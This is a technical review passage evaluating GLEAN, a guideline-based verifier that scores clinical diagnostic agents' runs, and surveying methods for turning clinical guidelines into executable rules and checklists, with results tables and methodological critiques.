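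The discount helps too. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for k measurements with normally distributed errors and a correlation of ρ between each pair. Together they are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent measurements. The table compares this, for ρ = 0.5, with how much GLEAN counts a series of identical ratings:

| Number of steps with the same rating | Plain sum | GLEAN's discounted sum | Worth at a correlation of 0.5 |
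|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.99 | 1.78 |

The last two columns both approach 2 as the number of steps grows. Zhang and colleagues didn't choose the discount for this reason, and the true correlation between ratings is unknown. But if later ratings largely repeat earlier ones, a discounted sum is much closer to the right total than a plain sum.

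Neither correction works when the amount of overlap differs between runs. One agent might order an examination, a blood test and a scan that each provide new evidence, while another keeps restating the patient's history. If both receive the same ratings, GLEAN gives both runs the same probability, though the first agent has much stronger evidence for its diagnosis.

Discounting evidence too much also does harm. Shao and colleagues gave language models six reports about a hidden fact, three from each of two sources. Each model answered the same cases with and without an instruction to count each source only once. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction moved answers closer to the exact probability when reports from the same source were copies. When the errors in those reports were independent, it moved answers further away because the model ignored useful evidence. GLEAN's fixed discount carries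 the same risk if an early examination and a later scan provide separate evidence.

Overlap between guidelines is less of a problem because GLEAN takes the average and minimum of their ratings instead of adding them up, so three guidelines that agree don't count as three times the evidence. This is sensible, since the same model reads all three and may make the same mistake on each. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that treating judges with shared errors as independent can make a panel overconfident, and that adding more judges doesn't fix this.

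But averaging also prevents GLEAN from learning to give reliable guidelines more weight. Li could weight each judge separately because the same judges assessed every case, and could even reverse the votes of a judge that was usually wrong. GLEAN's guidelines change with the diagnosis, so an unreliable one counts as much as a good one.

More labelled cases would allow a finer correction for overlapping evidence. In the UCSF example, logistic regression lowers the weight of each ultrasound sign when both are in the model, and an extra term for cases with both signs accounts for the remaining overlap. GLEAN could learn separate weights for the examination, the blood tests and the scan, with extra terms for pairs that tend to give the same information. A hundred trajectories are probably too few to estimate them all reliably.

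## What the tests of GLEAN establish

Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on the stepwise diagnostic task from Hager and colleagues, using patients with diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis. They left out appendicitis, the most common disease in the dataset and the one the models in the original study diagnosed best. The agents were two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and in the main tests each also judged its own runs.

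The agents attempted each case several times, with enough randomness for the attempts to differ. Zhang and colleagues then assembled 2,000 trajectories per agent, half ending in the right diagnosis and half in a wrong one.

The even split between right and wrong runs holds overall but not for each disease. When a verifier ranks runs very well, nearly all the right ones land in its top half, so Risk@0.5 roughly indicates how many runs were right. By this estimate, about 60% of the cholecystitis runs were right, about half of the diverticulitis runs, and at most about 42% of the pancreatitis runs. The low share of right pancreatitis runs explains how GLEAN could have an AUROC of 0.95 on the smaller agent's runs for that disease in one test while 32% of the diagnoses in its most confident half were wrong.

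### Results against the baselines

The table averages each method's results over the six combinations of agent and disease.

| Method | AUROC | AUROC, lowest to highest | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.71 | 0.62–0.79 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| LLM judge | 0.73 | 0.64–0.82 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Self-verification | 0.76 | 0.68–0.79 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.72–0.86 | – | – |
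| Self-consistency, 16 runs | 0.84 | 0.76–0.91 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| P(True) with the trajectory and a guideline | 0.82 | 0.76–0.86 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Med-PRM | 0.69 | 0.59–0.81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.78 | 0.70–0.83 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 0.87 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.93 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines and active verification | 0.94 | 0.91–0.99 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

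The abstract of *GLEAN* reports improvements over the best baseline of 12% in AUROC and 50% in Brier score, both of which are relative changes. Compared with self-consistency, AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.94, and the Brier score fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

With a single guideline, GLEAN had only a small lead and didn't always beat the baselines. Self-consistency did slightly better on the smaller agent's diverticulitis runs (0.90 against 0.89). On pancreatitis, P(True) with the same guideline beat GLEAN for both agents, by about 0.02. With three guidelines, GLEAN had a higher AUROC and a lower Brier score than every baseline in all six combinations of agent and disease, but the plain LLM judge had a slightly lower ECE on the larger agent's cholecystitis runs.

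Risk@0.5 over all three diseases together is probably the most useful figure for a hospital. It is the share of diagnoses that were wrong among the half GLEAN was most confident in. With three guidelines, it was 17% for the smaller agent and 13% for the larger one. This is a big improvement, since half of all the runs were wrong, but the error rate is still too high for a hospital to act on those diagnoses without review.

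### Separating knowledge from calibration

To measure what each part of GLEAN contributes, Zhang and colleagues built it up one part at a time, with the smaller model, one guideline and all three diseases together:

| Version | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.372 | 0.380 |
| Adding the trajectory | 0.694 | 0.366 | 0.372 |
| Adding the guideline | 0.794 | 0.261 | 0.270 |
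| Rating each step and adding up the ratings | 0.855 | 0.223 | 0.237 |
| Adding the calibrator | 0.857 | 0.036 | 0.155 |
| Full system with an empty guideline | 0.632 | 0.092 | 0.242 |
| Full system with a short abstract of the guideline | 0.757 | 0.063 | 0.204 |

The results fit both suspected causes, a lack of knowledge and poor calibration. The guideline text raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.79, and adding up ratings for each step raised it to 0.85. The calibrator then improved ECE and the Brier score but hardly affected AUROC.

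With an empty guideline, the ECE was still only 0.09, but the Brier score was 0.24, close to the 0.25 that a verifier would get by always outputting 0.5.

The table also suggests that adding up step ratings helps only when the judge has a standard to rate the steps against. Without guideline text, the full system had a lower AUROC (0.63) than a single question about the whole run (0.69). Part of that drop may come from the prompt, which still included an instruction to check each step against a guideline. Adding the guideline raised the full system's AUROC by 0.22, about twice as much as it raised the single question's.

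The pooled ECE of 0.036 slightly understates the calibration error. For the same version of GLEAN, ECE was 0.05 on diverticulitis, 0.06 on cholecystitis and 0.09 on pancreatitis. Errors in opposite directions cancel when the diseases are pooled. For example, if a score of 0.6 means a 70% chance of being right for cholecystitis patients and a 50% chance for pancreatitis patients, and there are equal numbers of each, the pooled scores look perfectly calibrated even though they are off by 0.1 for every patient. The share of correct runs differs between diseases, which could easily produce such a pattern.

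### Choosing among sixteen attempts

For the best-of-N test, each agent made 16 attempts at every case, and each verifier chose the one it scored highest:

| Method of choosing | Smaller agent | Larger agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 52.2% | 58.9% |
| P(True) | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| Med-PRM | 58.4% | 66.0% |
| LLM judge | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Self-consistency | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| P(True) with the trajectory and a guideline | 72.4% | 69.0% |
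| GLEAN, one guideline | 73.6% | 71.7% |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 76.6% | 78.3% |

Averaged over the two agents, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 77.5% with GLEAN. Self-consistency reached 69.7% without it, so the fairest measure of GLEAN's contribution here is its lead of about 8 percentage points over self-consistency.

Those 8 points are expensive. Zhang and colleagues compared costs for checking one diagnosis by the smaller agent:

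| Method | Model calls | Tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, 16 runs | 78.3 | 135,200 | 0.837 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 4.7 | 22,100 | 0.857 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 14.0 | 78,000 | 0.914 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines and active verification | 20.3 | 132,700 | 0.935 |

For a single diagnosis, GLEAN with one guideline uses fewer tokens than self-consistency and performs slightly better. Its tokens also take less compute to process, because the judge mostly reads and generates only one token per rating. With active verification, GLEAN no longer uses fewer tokens. This step adds 6.3 calls on average, and a full second check of a typical run takes about 14, so it probably ran on around 45% of cases.

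The comparison reverses when the task is to choose among 16 attempts, where GLEAN with three guidelines uses roughly ten times as many tokens as self-consistency. Both methods need the attempts themselves, which take 135,000 tokens in total. Self-consistency then only counts the answers, while GLEAN rates every attempt at 78,000 tokens each, which adds about 1.2 million tokens.

### Checking a different agent

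A hospital may want to keep its verifier when it replaces its agent. Zhang and colleagues tried each judge, with the calibrator fitted for it, on the other agent's runs, using three guidelines:

| Judge and calibrator | AUROC, smaller agent's runs | ECE | AUROC, larger agent's runs | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.914 | 0.042 | 0.906 | 0.031 |
| Larger model | 0.920 | 0.117 | 0.939 | 0.055 |

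The rankings transferred well in both directions. The smaller model reached 0.91 when it judged the larger agent, which is encouraging because the judge was weaker than the agent. The probabilities transferred only when the smaller model judged the larger agent. When the larger model judged the smaller agent, ECE was nearly three times as high as when the smaller agent's own model judged it.

This was also an easy test of transfer. Both agents are Qwen models, and both sets of runs were chosen so that half were correct, so the base rate hardly changed. If a new agent were right 80% of the time, the change in base rate would add to the error from whatever produced the 0.117.

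### The study with clinicians

Three clinicians each reviewed 50 trajectories of three to eight steps. The trajectories included both right and wrong diagnoses, and some in which GLEAN's confidence shifted sharply. For each step, a web page showed the agent's observation, reasoning and action, along with GLEAN's confidence and uncertainty. The clinicians marked the agent's first diagnostic error and the step that led to the right diagnosis, if there was one. They also rated GLEAN's scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

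They gave an average of 4.36 for how easily they could use the scores to understand the agent's reliability, 4.12 for usefulness in reviewing the run and 4.67 for overall usefulness. One commented that the confidence scores were "useful to know where to review".

The clinicians liked GLEAN's scores, but nobody reviewed runs without them, so the study can't show whether the scores helped clinicians find more errors or work faster. The three clinicians agreed substantially on diagnostic errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, but they all saw the same scores. If a sudden fall in confidence drew them all to the same step, that alone would raise their agreement.

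Zhang and colleagues also report that 87% of the ratings for ease of use fell within one point of each other. With ratings this high, that isn't hard to achieve. Suppose 52% of ratings are fives, 34% fours, 12% threes and 2% twos, which gives the reported average and nearly the reported spread. Two people drawing ratings at random from that distribution would be within a point of each other 84% of the time. (If the 87% means that all three clinicians agreed within a point, it is more impressive, since chance would give about 70%.)

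A better study would have each clinician review half of the runs with scores and half without, in random order, and count the errors they caught. It should include many runs to which GLEAN gave a confident but wrong score, because such a score could do harm by persuading a clinician to stop looking for errors.

### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

The objections from here on are inferences from the design that Zhang and colleagues describe, and mostly need new experiments to settle.

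The outcome reward model was trained on the same 100 labelled trajectories as GLEAN's calibrator, but Zhang and colleagues describe no calibration of the other baselines. The ECE and Brier comparisons therefore set GLEAN's calibrated scores against those baselines' raw scores. This doesn't affect the AUROC comparison, because recalibrating a single score doesn't change how it ranks trajectories.

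The ablation gives a rough estimate of how much calibration would improve self-consistency's Brier score. Calibrated versions of GLEAN with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.86 had Brier scores of 0.20 and 0.16. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.84, so calibration might lower its Brier score from 0.189 to about 0.165. GLEAN with active verification had a Brier score of 0.099 in the same comparison, so its advantage would shrink from 47% to about 40%.

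A simple control is to fit the same logistic regression to every baseline on the same 100 labels. Mammen and colleagues did this in their study of coding agents, fitting a separate logistic calibrator even for the plain token-probability score.

The P(True) and LLM judge baselines received the agent's input and answer but not the steps in between, so their low scores partly reflect missing evidence. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test the obvious competitor, a judge that reads the whole run and all three guidelines, reasons in writing and then gives one score. The nearest baseline they tested had one guideline and answered with a single word.

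The way the tests grouped self-consistency's answers may have hurt its results. Two diagnoses counted as the same if an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, gave them a similarity above 0.6. Different diseases with similar names, such as cholecystitis and cholangitis (an infection of the bile ducts), could therefore have counted as one. Matching the answers by disease would give a fairer result.

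Zhang and colleagues chose how GLEAN combines the guideline ratings after comparing how the options performed, which tends to make the final figures slightly too good. The effect is probably tiny here, because the combination they chose had an AUROC of 0.9138 for the smaller agent, compared with 0.9114 when using only the minimum rating.

### Whether the named disease gives the answer away

The most serious objection concerns the AUROC itself. GLEAN chooses guidelines to match the diagnosis a run names, so for pancreatitis patients it rates all the right runs against pancreatitis guidelines and the wrong runs against other texts. If the judge is more likely to answer YES with a pancreatitis guideline in its prompt than with an article on gastritis, whatever the patient's record contains, GLEAN would separate right runs from wrong ones without using the steps at all.

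Pooling the diseases doesn't remove the problem. Consider a crude verifier that looks only at the diagnosis and gives a score of 1 if it is diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis and 0 if it is anything else. Every right diagnosis scores 1, because the test included no patients with other diseases. If u is the share of wrong diagnoses that also name one of the three, then

AUROC = (1 − u) + u/2 = 1 − u/2

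If 20% of the wrong diagnoses name one of the three, this verifier has an AUROC of 0.90 without using any medical knowledge. It would match GLEAN with one guideline on the smaller agent's runs if that share were 29%, and GLEAN with three guidelines if it were 17%. The actual share is unknown because Zhang and colleagues don't report what the wrong diagnoses were.

The improvement from using three guidelines could partly have the same cause. Most of the improvement came from the minimum rating. If the collection has several good articles on pancreatitis but only one on a rarer condition, the second and third guidelines chosen for the rarer condition will fit badly and lower the minimum. The minimum would then measure how well the collection covers the named disease.

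GLEAN reached an AUROC of 0.86 with the full guidelines but only 0.76 with short abstracts, which counts against the objection. An abstract identifies the disease just as clearly, so the extra detail shouldn't have mattered much if GLEAN worked only by revealing the disease. This isn't conclusive, since the judge's readiness to answer YES may also vary more between diseases with full texts. But at least some of GLEAN's advantage probably comes from the content of the guidelines.

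Researchers could settle the matter by comparing right and wrong runs that name the same disease. All runs that end in "pancreatitis" share the same guidelines, so any separation between right and wrong ones has to come from the patient's findings and the agent's steps. This is also closer to how a hospital would use the verifier, since the hospital knows the agent's answer but not the patient's disease. The test would need patients with other conditions that agents mistake for pancreatitis, and some could come from the appendicitis patients that Zhang and colleagues left out. A good first step would be to report the AUROC of the crude verifier, which would take almost no work.

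### Rival diagnoses

Active verification could also leak part of the answer, because its pool of rival diagnoses depended on each patient's true disease. But this can't explain GLEAN's main results, since active verification raised the average AUROC only from 0.93 to 0.94, and the choice among 16 attempts didn't use it. Checking rivals also isn't the only source of that small gain. In a separate test with the smaller model, consulting an extra guideline without checking rivals raised AUROC from 0.914 to 0.932, and checking rivals without the extra guideline raised it to 0.930.

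A fixed list of rival diagnoses would avoid the leak. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses patients with abdominal pain. Its prompt lists appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis as the possible diagnoses. Whichever one the agent names, the other three can serve as rivals, so nobody needs to know the patient's disease to choose them. A real emergency department would need a much longer list.

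### Stronger judges

Guidelines may help a weak judge more than a strong one. GLEAN with one guideline had an average AUROC 0.19 above that of P(True) with the smaller model, and 0.12 above it with the larger one. The agents changed along with the judges, so the judges' strength may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits the idea that a stronger model has already learned more of the guideline's content. A frontier model might gain even less, though it might also make better use of a long guideline.

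Privacy rules make it hard, though perhaps not impossible, to test frontier models on these patients' records. *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), guidance from PhysioNet, the repository that distributes the records, suggested Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock for researchers who wanted to use hosted models. PhysioNet's newer *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) requires that outside services keep none of the data and strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers could follow that recommendation by running a much stronger downloadable model on their own computers. The useful experiment is to have such a model judge the runs of an equally strong agent, both with the full guidelines and with empty ones.

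### Right diagnoses from careless work

As in the original task, a run counted as correct whenever its final diagnosis was correct. If GLEAN gives a low score to a run that skips a required blood test but correctly ends in "pancreatitis", that score counts against GLEAN.

Researchers could use Hager and colleagues' list of required blood tests to check whether GLEAN gives lower scores to runs that skip some of them. Among runs with the right diagnosis, they could measure how often GLEAN scores those that requested tests from every category on the list above those that did not. The real doctors had ordered tests from every category, so the results were available to any agent that requested them.

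Labels for a fuller test also exist in respiratory medicine. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) used 188 complex respiratory cases that unfold in three stages. As the evidence came in, experts recorded which diagnoses to consider and which tests to order, and separated what was required from what was acceptable. With these labels, a verifier gets credit for catching a missing medical test whether or not the diagnosis is right.

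### A test outside medicine

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, rebuilt GLEAN from its description because they found no public code for it. Their agents checked public records, such as software vulnerability reports and clinical-trial registrations, against written requirements, which took the place of clinical guidelines. The study is therefore not a replication on patients. An agent could state one of three conclusions of increasing strength, for example that a report identifies the affected software or that it is ready for investigation.

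After calibration on 100 runs, GLEAN had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.06 on 466 new conclusions. These results are close to those it had with one guideline in medicine, and are some evidence against the worry about named diseases. Each of the three conclusions can be right for one record and wrong for another, so the conclusion alone reveals less about whether it is right than a diagnosis does in the medical test. It may still reveal something, since stronger conclusions are harder to justify.

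GLEAN was less impressive at deciding which conclusions to accept. Khosravi and Huo accepted every conclusion with a probability of at least 0.5, which included 311 of the 338 supported conclusions but also 69 of the 128 unsupported ones. The share of unsupported conclusions fell from 27% before the check to 18% among those accepted. A higher threshold would have rejected more unsupported conclusions, but also more supported ones.

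Khosravi and Huo compared GLEAN with their own system, but they had to leave out GLEAN's step of consulting extra guidelines because there were none. They also ran none of the simpler verifiers, such as P(True) or self-consistency, so the test doesn't show whether GLEAN beats them outside medicine. Their own system uses a program to compare the recorded results with the requirements, and it accepted no unsupported conclusions. It had an advantage that a diagnostic verifier lacks, because the benchmark's requirements were already executable rules, and the same rules defined the right answers.

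## Turning guidelines into rules and checklists

Clinical guidelines are mostly prose, unlike the ready-made rules in Khosravi and Huo's test. GLEAN has a language model read that prose. The alternative is to break a guideline into separate conditions and check them one at a time. Specialists have done this by hand since the 1990s, in formal languages such as the Arden Syntax. Each guideline took a lot of expert work, but language models can now write most of the rules.

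### From a sentence to a program

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to convert guidelines into small Python functions, which then generated practice questions for training a medical model. One recommendation, simplified here, covers collecting urine from a child with a suspected kidney infection. Staff should use a clean catch, in which the child urinates into a sterile container, or a catheter if a reliable clean catch isn't possible.

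GPT-5.4 first picks out whom the recommendation covers, the condition, the action and any exception. For this example, that gives two condition-action rules:

- If the child needs a urine test and a reliable clean catch is possible, use a clean catch.
- If the child needs a urine test and a reliable clean catch isn't possible, use a catheter.

The model then arranges the conditions into a decision tree, in which each branching point is a condition and each end point an action. Here the tree branches on whether the child needs the test and then on whether a clean catch is reliable. Finally, an ordinary program translates the tree into code. A correct version would look like this:

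```
def collect_urine(test_needed, clean_catch_reliable):
    if not test_needed:
        return []
    if clean_catch_reliable:
        return ["clean catch"]
    return ["catheter"]
```

The function that Shen and colleagues obtained could return both methods when a clean catch wasn't reliable. It added the exception to the general rule instead of replacing the rule with the exception. The code ran without errors and matched its decision tree, so it passed the automatic checks. Shen and colleagues found the mistake by comparing the function with the guideline. A verifier that used this function might require both procedures or accept the wrong one.

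The pipeline produced 2,793 working functions from 841 documents in the collection that GLEAN also searches. It discarded about a quarter of the 3,796 usable recommendations because their trees failed a check for completeness and clarity. It also took at most eight recommendations from any one document. That may be enough for writing practice questions, but the limit could exclude the recommendation a verifier needs for a particular patient.

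Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *CPGPrompt*, checked by hand every tree built from guidelines on headache, lower back pain and prostate cancer. Their corrections show which parts of a guideline are hard to convert. Some branches need only one fact. For example, a patient with a thunderclap headache, which reaches full intensity within seconds, goes straight to the emergency department. Other branches need counting, such as a diagnosis of migraine, which requires at least two of three features. The model sometimes got the required number wrong or merged separate findings. It also had trouble with time limits, such as whether symptoms had lasted more than a certain number of weeks.

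### How accurate the converted rules are

For *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 converted British cancer guidelines into logic rules. One recommendation is to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other problems. In plain notation, the resulting rule is:

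consider urgent CT if (age ≥ 60) AND (weight loss) AND (at least 1 of: diarrhoea, back pain, abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, constipation, new-onset diabetes)

The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then defined the relations between them (having a symptom, offering a scan), and finally wrote the rules. It produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text, and their ratings agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 for both guidelines.

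The clinicians rated most of the pancreatic cancer rules correct. They rated a smaller share of the lung cancer rules correct, 54.8%, probably because all the worked examples in the prompts came from the pancreatic cancer guideline. Writing the lung cancer rules in a single step gave a similar result, 58.2%.

Most faults were omissions, and invented content was rare. A rule might leave out the word "urgent", or fail to say that a CT scan should come before draining the bile duct. Such omissions tend to make a verifier too lenient. Without "urgent" in the rule, an agent that ordered a routine scan would pass. Some guideline statements can't sensibly be turned into a rule for a single patient, such as one about how regional cancer services should organise access to scans.

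### Missing and misread facts

A correct rule still needs correct facts about the patient. Gupta and colleagues tested the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions from oncologists. A language model extracted the facts, and a logic program worked out which recommendations applied.

The system's F1 score averaged 82.5% across the 20 patients. Gupta and colleagues counted 77 recommendations that should have applied. The system found 59 of them and added seven that didn't apply. One recommendation applied to all 20 patients, and the system found it every time. Excluding that recommendation, the system found 39 of 57, or 68%. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to missing or extra patient facts rather than to the rules.

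The logic program also treats every fact missing from its input as false. One of the pancreatic cancer rules applies to patients without jaundice, so if nobody recorded whether the patient had jaundice, the program assumes there was none. This would be a serious flaw in a verifier for agents, because an agent that never examined the patient would look the same as one that did and found nothing.

A rule-based verifier therefore needs "unknown" as a third value besides "yes" and "no". It could then also detect skipped steps. If a rule depends on a condition that is still unknown at the end of the run, the agent has skipped a step. LLM judges often miss this kind of omission in clinical notes.

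Deng and colleagues' system also had trouble with negative findings. GPT-4o answers a yes-or-no question at each branch of the tree, and a program counts the answers and follows the branch. On invented patient notes, the system referred every patient who needed a referral, but a system that referred everyone would have done the same. All 99 of the back pain notes and 91 of the 96 prostate notes called for a referral. The reported precision implies that the system also referred more than 20 of the 30 headache patients who didn't need a referral. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the model mishandling phrases such as "denies neurological deficits".

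Choosing the exact pathway was harder. The F1 score was 0.44 for headache and 0.77 for prostate cancer, where many conditions are numerical thresholds on a blood test.

### Reviewing whole records

*GuideTree*, by Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), comes closer to verification, because its trees review finished medical records, mostly for insurance decisions. For instance, a patient qualifies under the rules for type 2 diabetes only if all four of these are true:

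- A hospital of at least the second tier has confirmed the diagnosis.
- There is blood-sugar evidence, such as a fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L on three occasions or an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of at least 6.5%.
- The patient has had the disease for at least a year.
- The patient has at least one complication.

For each check, a language model reads the relevant documents in full and returns yes or no with its evidence. A program then combines the answers. These are the results for chronic diseases with a large Qwen3 model, where macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two possible decisions:

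| Method | Macro-F1 | Same decision when repeated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record in one prompt | 56.2 | 78% | 128 s |
| Retrieved passages | 66.7 | 79% | 62 s |
| Agent that alternates reasoning and searching | 87.0 | 90% | 217 s |
| Tree written by experts | 92.4 | 99% | 21 s |
| GuideTree | 92.0 | 99% | 22 s |

GuideTree nearly matched the experts' tree, although it needed labelled cases as well as the guideline to build its own. It gives the same decision every time, which is useful for audits but means it also repeats its mistakes. Ge and colleagues could trace each failure to a particular check. Of 42 failures, 18 occurred because the check never opened the document with the evidence, and widening its search often fixed these. In five cases the policy was unclear.

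### MedDEx: a model reads and rules decide

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDEx, a system that plans treatment. A language model reads the patient's record and fills in the values the guideline requires. A program applies fixed rules to these values to select the treatment path. The model then writes the plan, choosing only among the options the rules allow.

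In one of their cases, surgeons had removed a 1.8 cm lung tumour from a patient. One of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer, and the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene that some drugs target. The model extracted these facts, and the program calculated the stage, T1bN1M0, from the tumour's size (T), the affected lymph node (N) and the absence of distant spread (M). Because there was no distant spread and the surgery was complete, the program selected the path for treatment after surgery. The model then recommended the drug osimertinib for at least three years, as the patient's own doctor had.

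Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx on two large benchmarks built from guideline decision trees. MEGA-CDP has 7,458 cases and requires a conclusion and the path to it, while MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions. These are the results with Qwen3-8B:

| Method | MEGA-CDP, agreement with the guideline's conclusion | MedGUIDE, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 83.2% | 68.8% |
| Model with retrieved guideline passages | 76.0% | 51.7% |
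| Best alternative to MedDEx | 83.7% | 69.4% |
| MedDEx | 96.3% | 69.7% |

The 96.3% is high partly because Lu and colleagues compiled the rules from the same trees that define the right conclusions, though without using the test answers. If the model extracts every fact correctly, the program should nearly always reach the benchmark's conclusion. The result therefore measures how well the system follows the guideline, not whether the guideline's advice is good for the patient. On MedGUIDE, several options often remained after the program applied the rules, so the model still had to choose, and the gain was under half a point.

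A third benchmark, LungCURE, compares plans with those that doctors wrote for 1,000 real lung cancer patients. Agreement was much lower there. MedDEx scored 57.6 out of 100 on the English records with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 49.2 for the best alternative.

### Having the text and applying it

Retrieving guideline passages lowered accuracy on both benchmarks, by 17 percentage points on MedGUIDE. Lu and colleagues didn't isolate the reason. A search can easily return the wrong branch of a guideline, or a branch without the condition that leads to it, and a small model may follow the retrieved text anyway.

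A better-controlled experiment removed the search. Lu and colleagues gave a model the patient's extracted facts and the correct cancer stage, and asked which of nine lung cancer treatment scenarios applied. They added help to the prompt bit by bit and compared the choices with the doctors' plans:

| How the scenario was chosen | All patients | Patients with distant spread |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the list of scenarios | 38.3% | 4.9% |
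| Adding the guideline's entry rules, word for word | 59.5% | 49.1% |
| Adding written reasoning | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| Adding nine worked examples | 35.4% | 11.0% |
| Program applying the rules to the same facts | 79.9% | 86.8% |

The text clearly helped, but the model with the exact rules in its prompt was still 20 points behind the program. Applying the rules means testing each condition in the right order and stopping at the first scenario that fits. A patient with distant spread, a targetable mutation and a cancer that has grown despite treatment also fits the broader scenario for distant spread and a targetable mutation, so only the order of the checks determines which scenario applies. With written reasoning, the model put 94.2% of patients in the right broad group of scenarios, the same share as the program, so most of its errors came from choosing the wrong scenario within the group.

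Shen and colleagues found a similar weakness in Qwen3.5-9B. Given the relevant guideline passage and complete patient information, the model chose the right action 58.7% of the time. When they changed one fact so that a different action became correct, it got both versions right in only 35% of pairs, compared with 51% for their own trained model. In a separate test on four diagnostic benchmarks, retrieving guidelines raised Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy by 0.8 points, so retrieval isn't always harmful.

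These models are all small, and frontier models probably apply written rules much better. Shen and colleagues even used a frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to produce the reference answers for their test of changed facts.

GLEAN's better results with guideline text don't contradict this. Its ratings only have to be higher on average for sound runs than for faulty ones, whereas one misapplied condition can put a patient on the wrong treatment.

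The program depends completely on its input, so if the model misses a cancerous lymph node, the program will calculate the wrong stage every time. In another test, Lu and colleagues kept the rules the same and made the input worse. The program chose the same scenario as the doctor for 67.0% of patients when it was given structured facts and a calculated stage, but for only 24.7% when it was given a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage. Even the full system, with Qwen2.5-7B, got the exact stage right in only 26.9% of the English records.

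### What MedDEx implies for verifiers

MedDEx makes decisions, and Lu and colleagues didn't test whether it can judge another agent's. A hospital could run it alongside an agent and flag every case in which the two disagree. Suppose the agent is right in 83 of 100 cases and the rules in 96. How useful the flags are depends on where the rules go wrong:

| The rules' four errors | Cases flagged | Agent's 17 errors caught | Correct decisions flagged |
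|---|---|---|---|
| In cases the agent got right | 21 | 17 | 4 |
| The same wrong answers as the agent's | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The two systems are likely to share errors if the same model reads the record for both. Using a second model, or a program that takes laboratory values directly from the database, would make shared errors less likely. If a hospital's rules were right more often than its agent, the hospital should let the rules decide and use the verifier to check the extracted facts against the record.

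MedDEx also starts from a complete record, while an agent has to gather its findings. Its model can mark some facts as unknown, including the type of tumour and the mutation status, so a verifier could use this feature to detect missing tests. It is less clear whether that would work for diagnosing abdominal pain, because a diagnosis often rests on weighing conflicting findings. Lu and colleagues do show that a program can apply a written rule more reliably than a small model can. They didn't measure how well rules separate an agent's right decisions from its wrong ones, so their results can't be compared with GLEAN's AUROC.

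### Checklists written by experts

Experts can also write a checklist for each case. Physicians did this for all 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, the 2025 collection that Afrasyab drew on. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each criterion, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), and the score compares the points earned with the maximum possible:

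score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

Criteria that describe faults carry negative points. *HealthBench*, UK Government BEIS's guide to running the benchmark, gives an example in which a response earns 5 points for explaining why the patient needs insulin. Suppose the rubric also gives 3 points for listing the signs of low blood sugar and takes away 6 for telling the patient to change the dose without asking a doctor. A response that does only the first two scores 8/8, or 1, and one that does all three scores 2/8, or 0.25. But the first response would still score 1 if it also stated ten times the right dose, because no criterion covers the size of the dose.

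The grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 34 widely used criteria. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians. A later check in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, was slightly less favourable. On 52 of the original English cases, its graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other.

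Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the responses and criteria they assessed. Little of this came from some physicians being consistently stricter than others, since differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Supplying the missing details might therefore improve agreement more than choosing stricter or more lenient graders.

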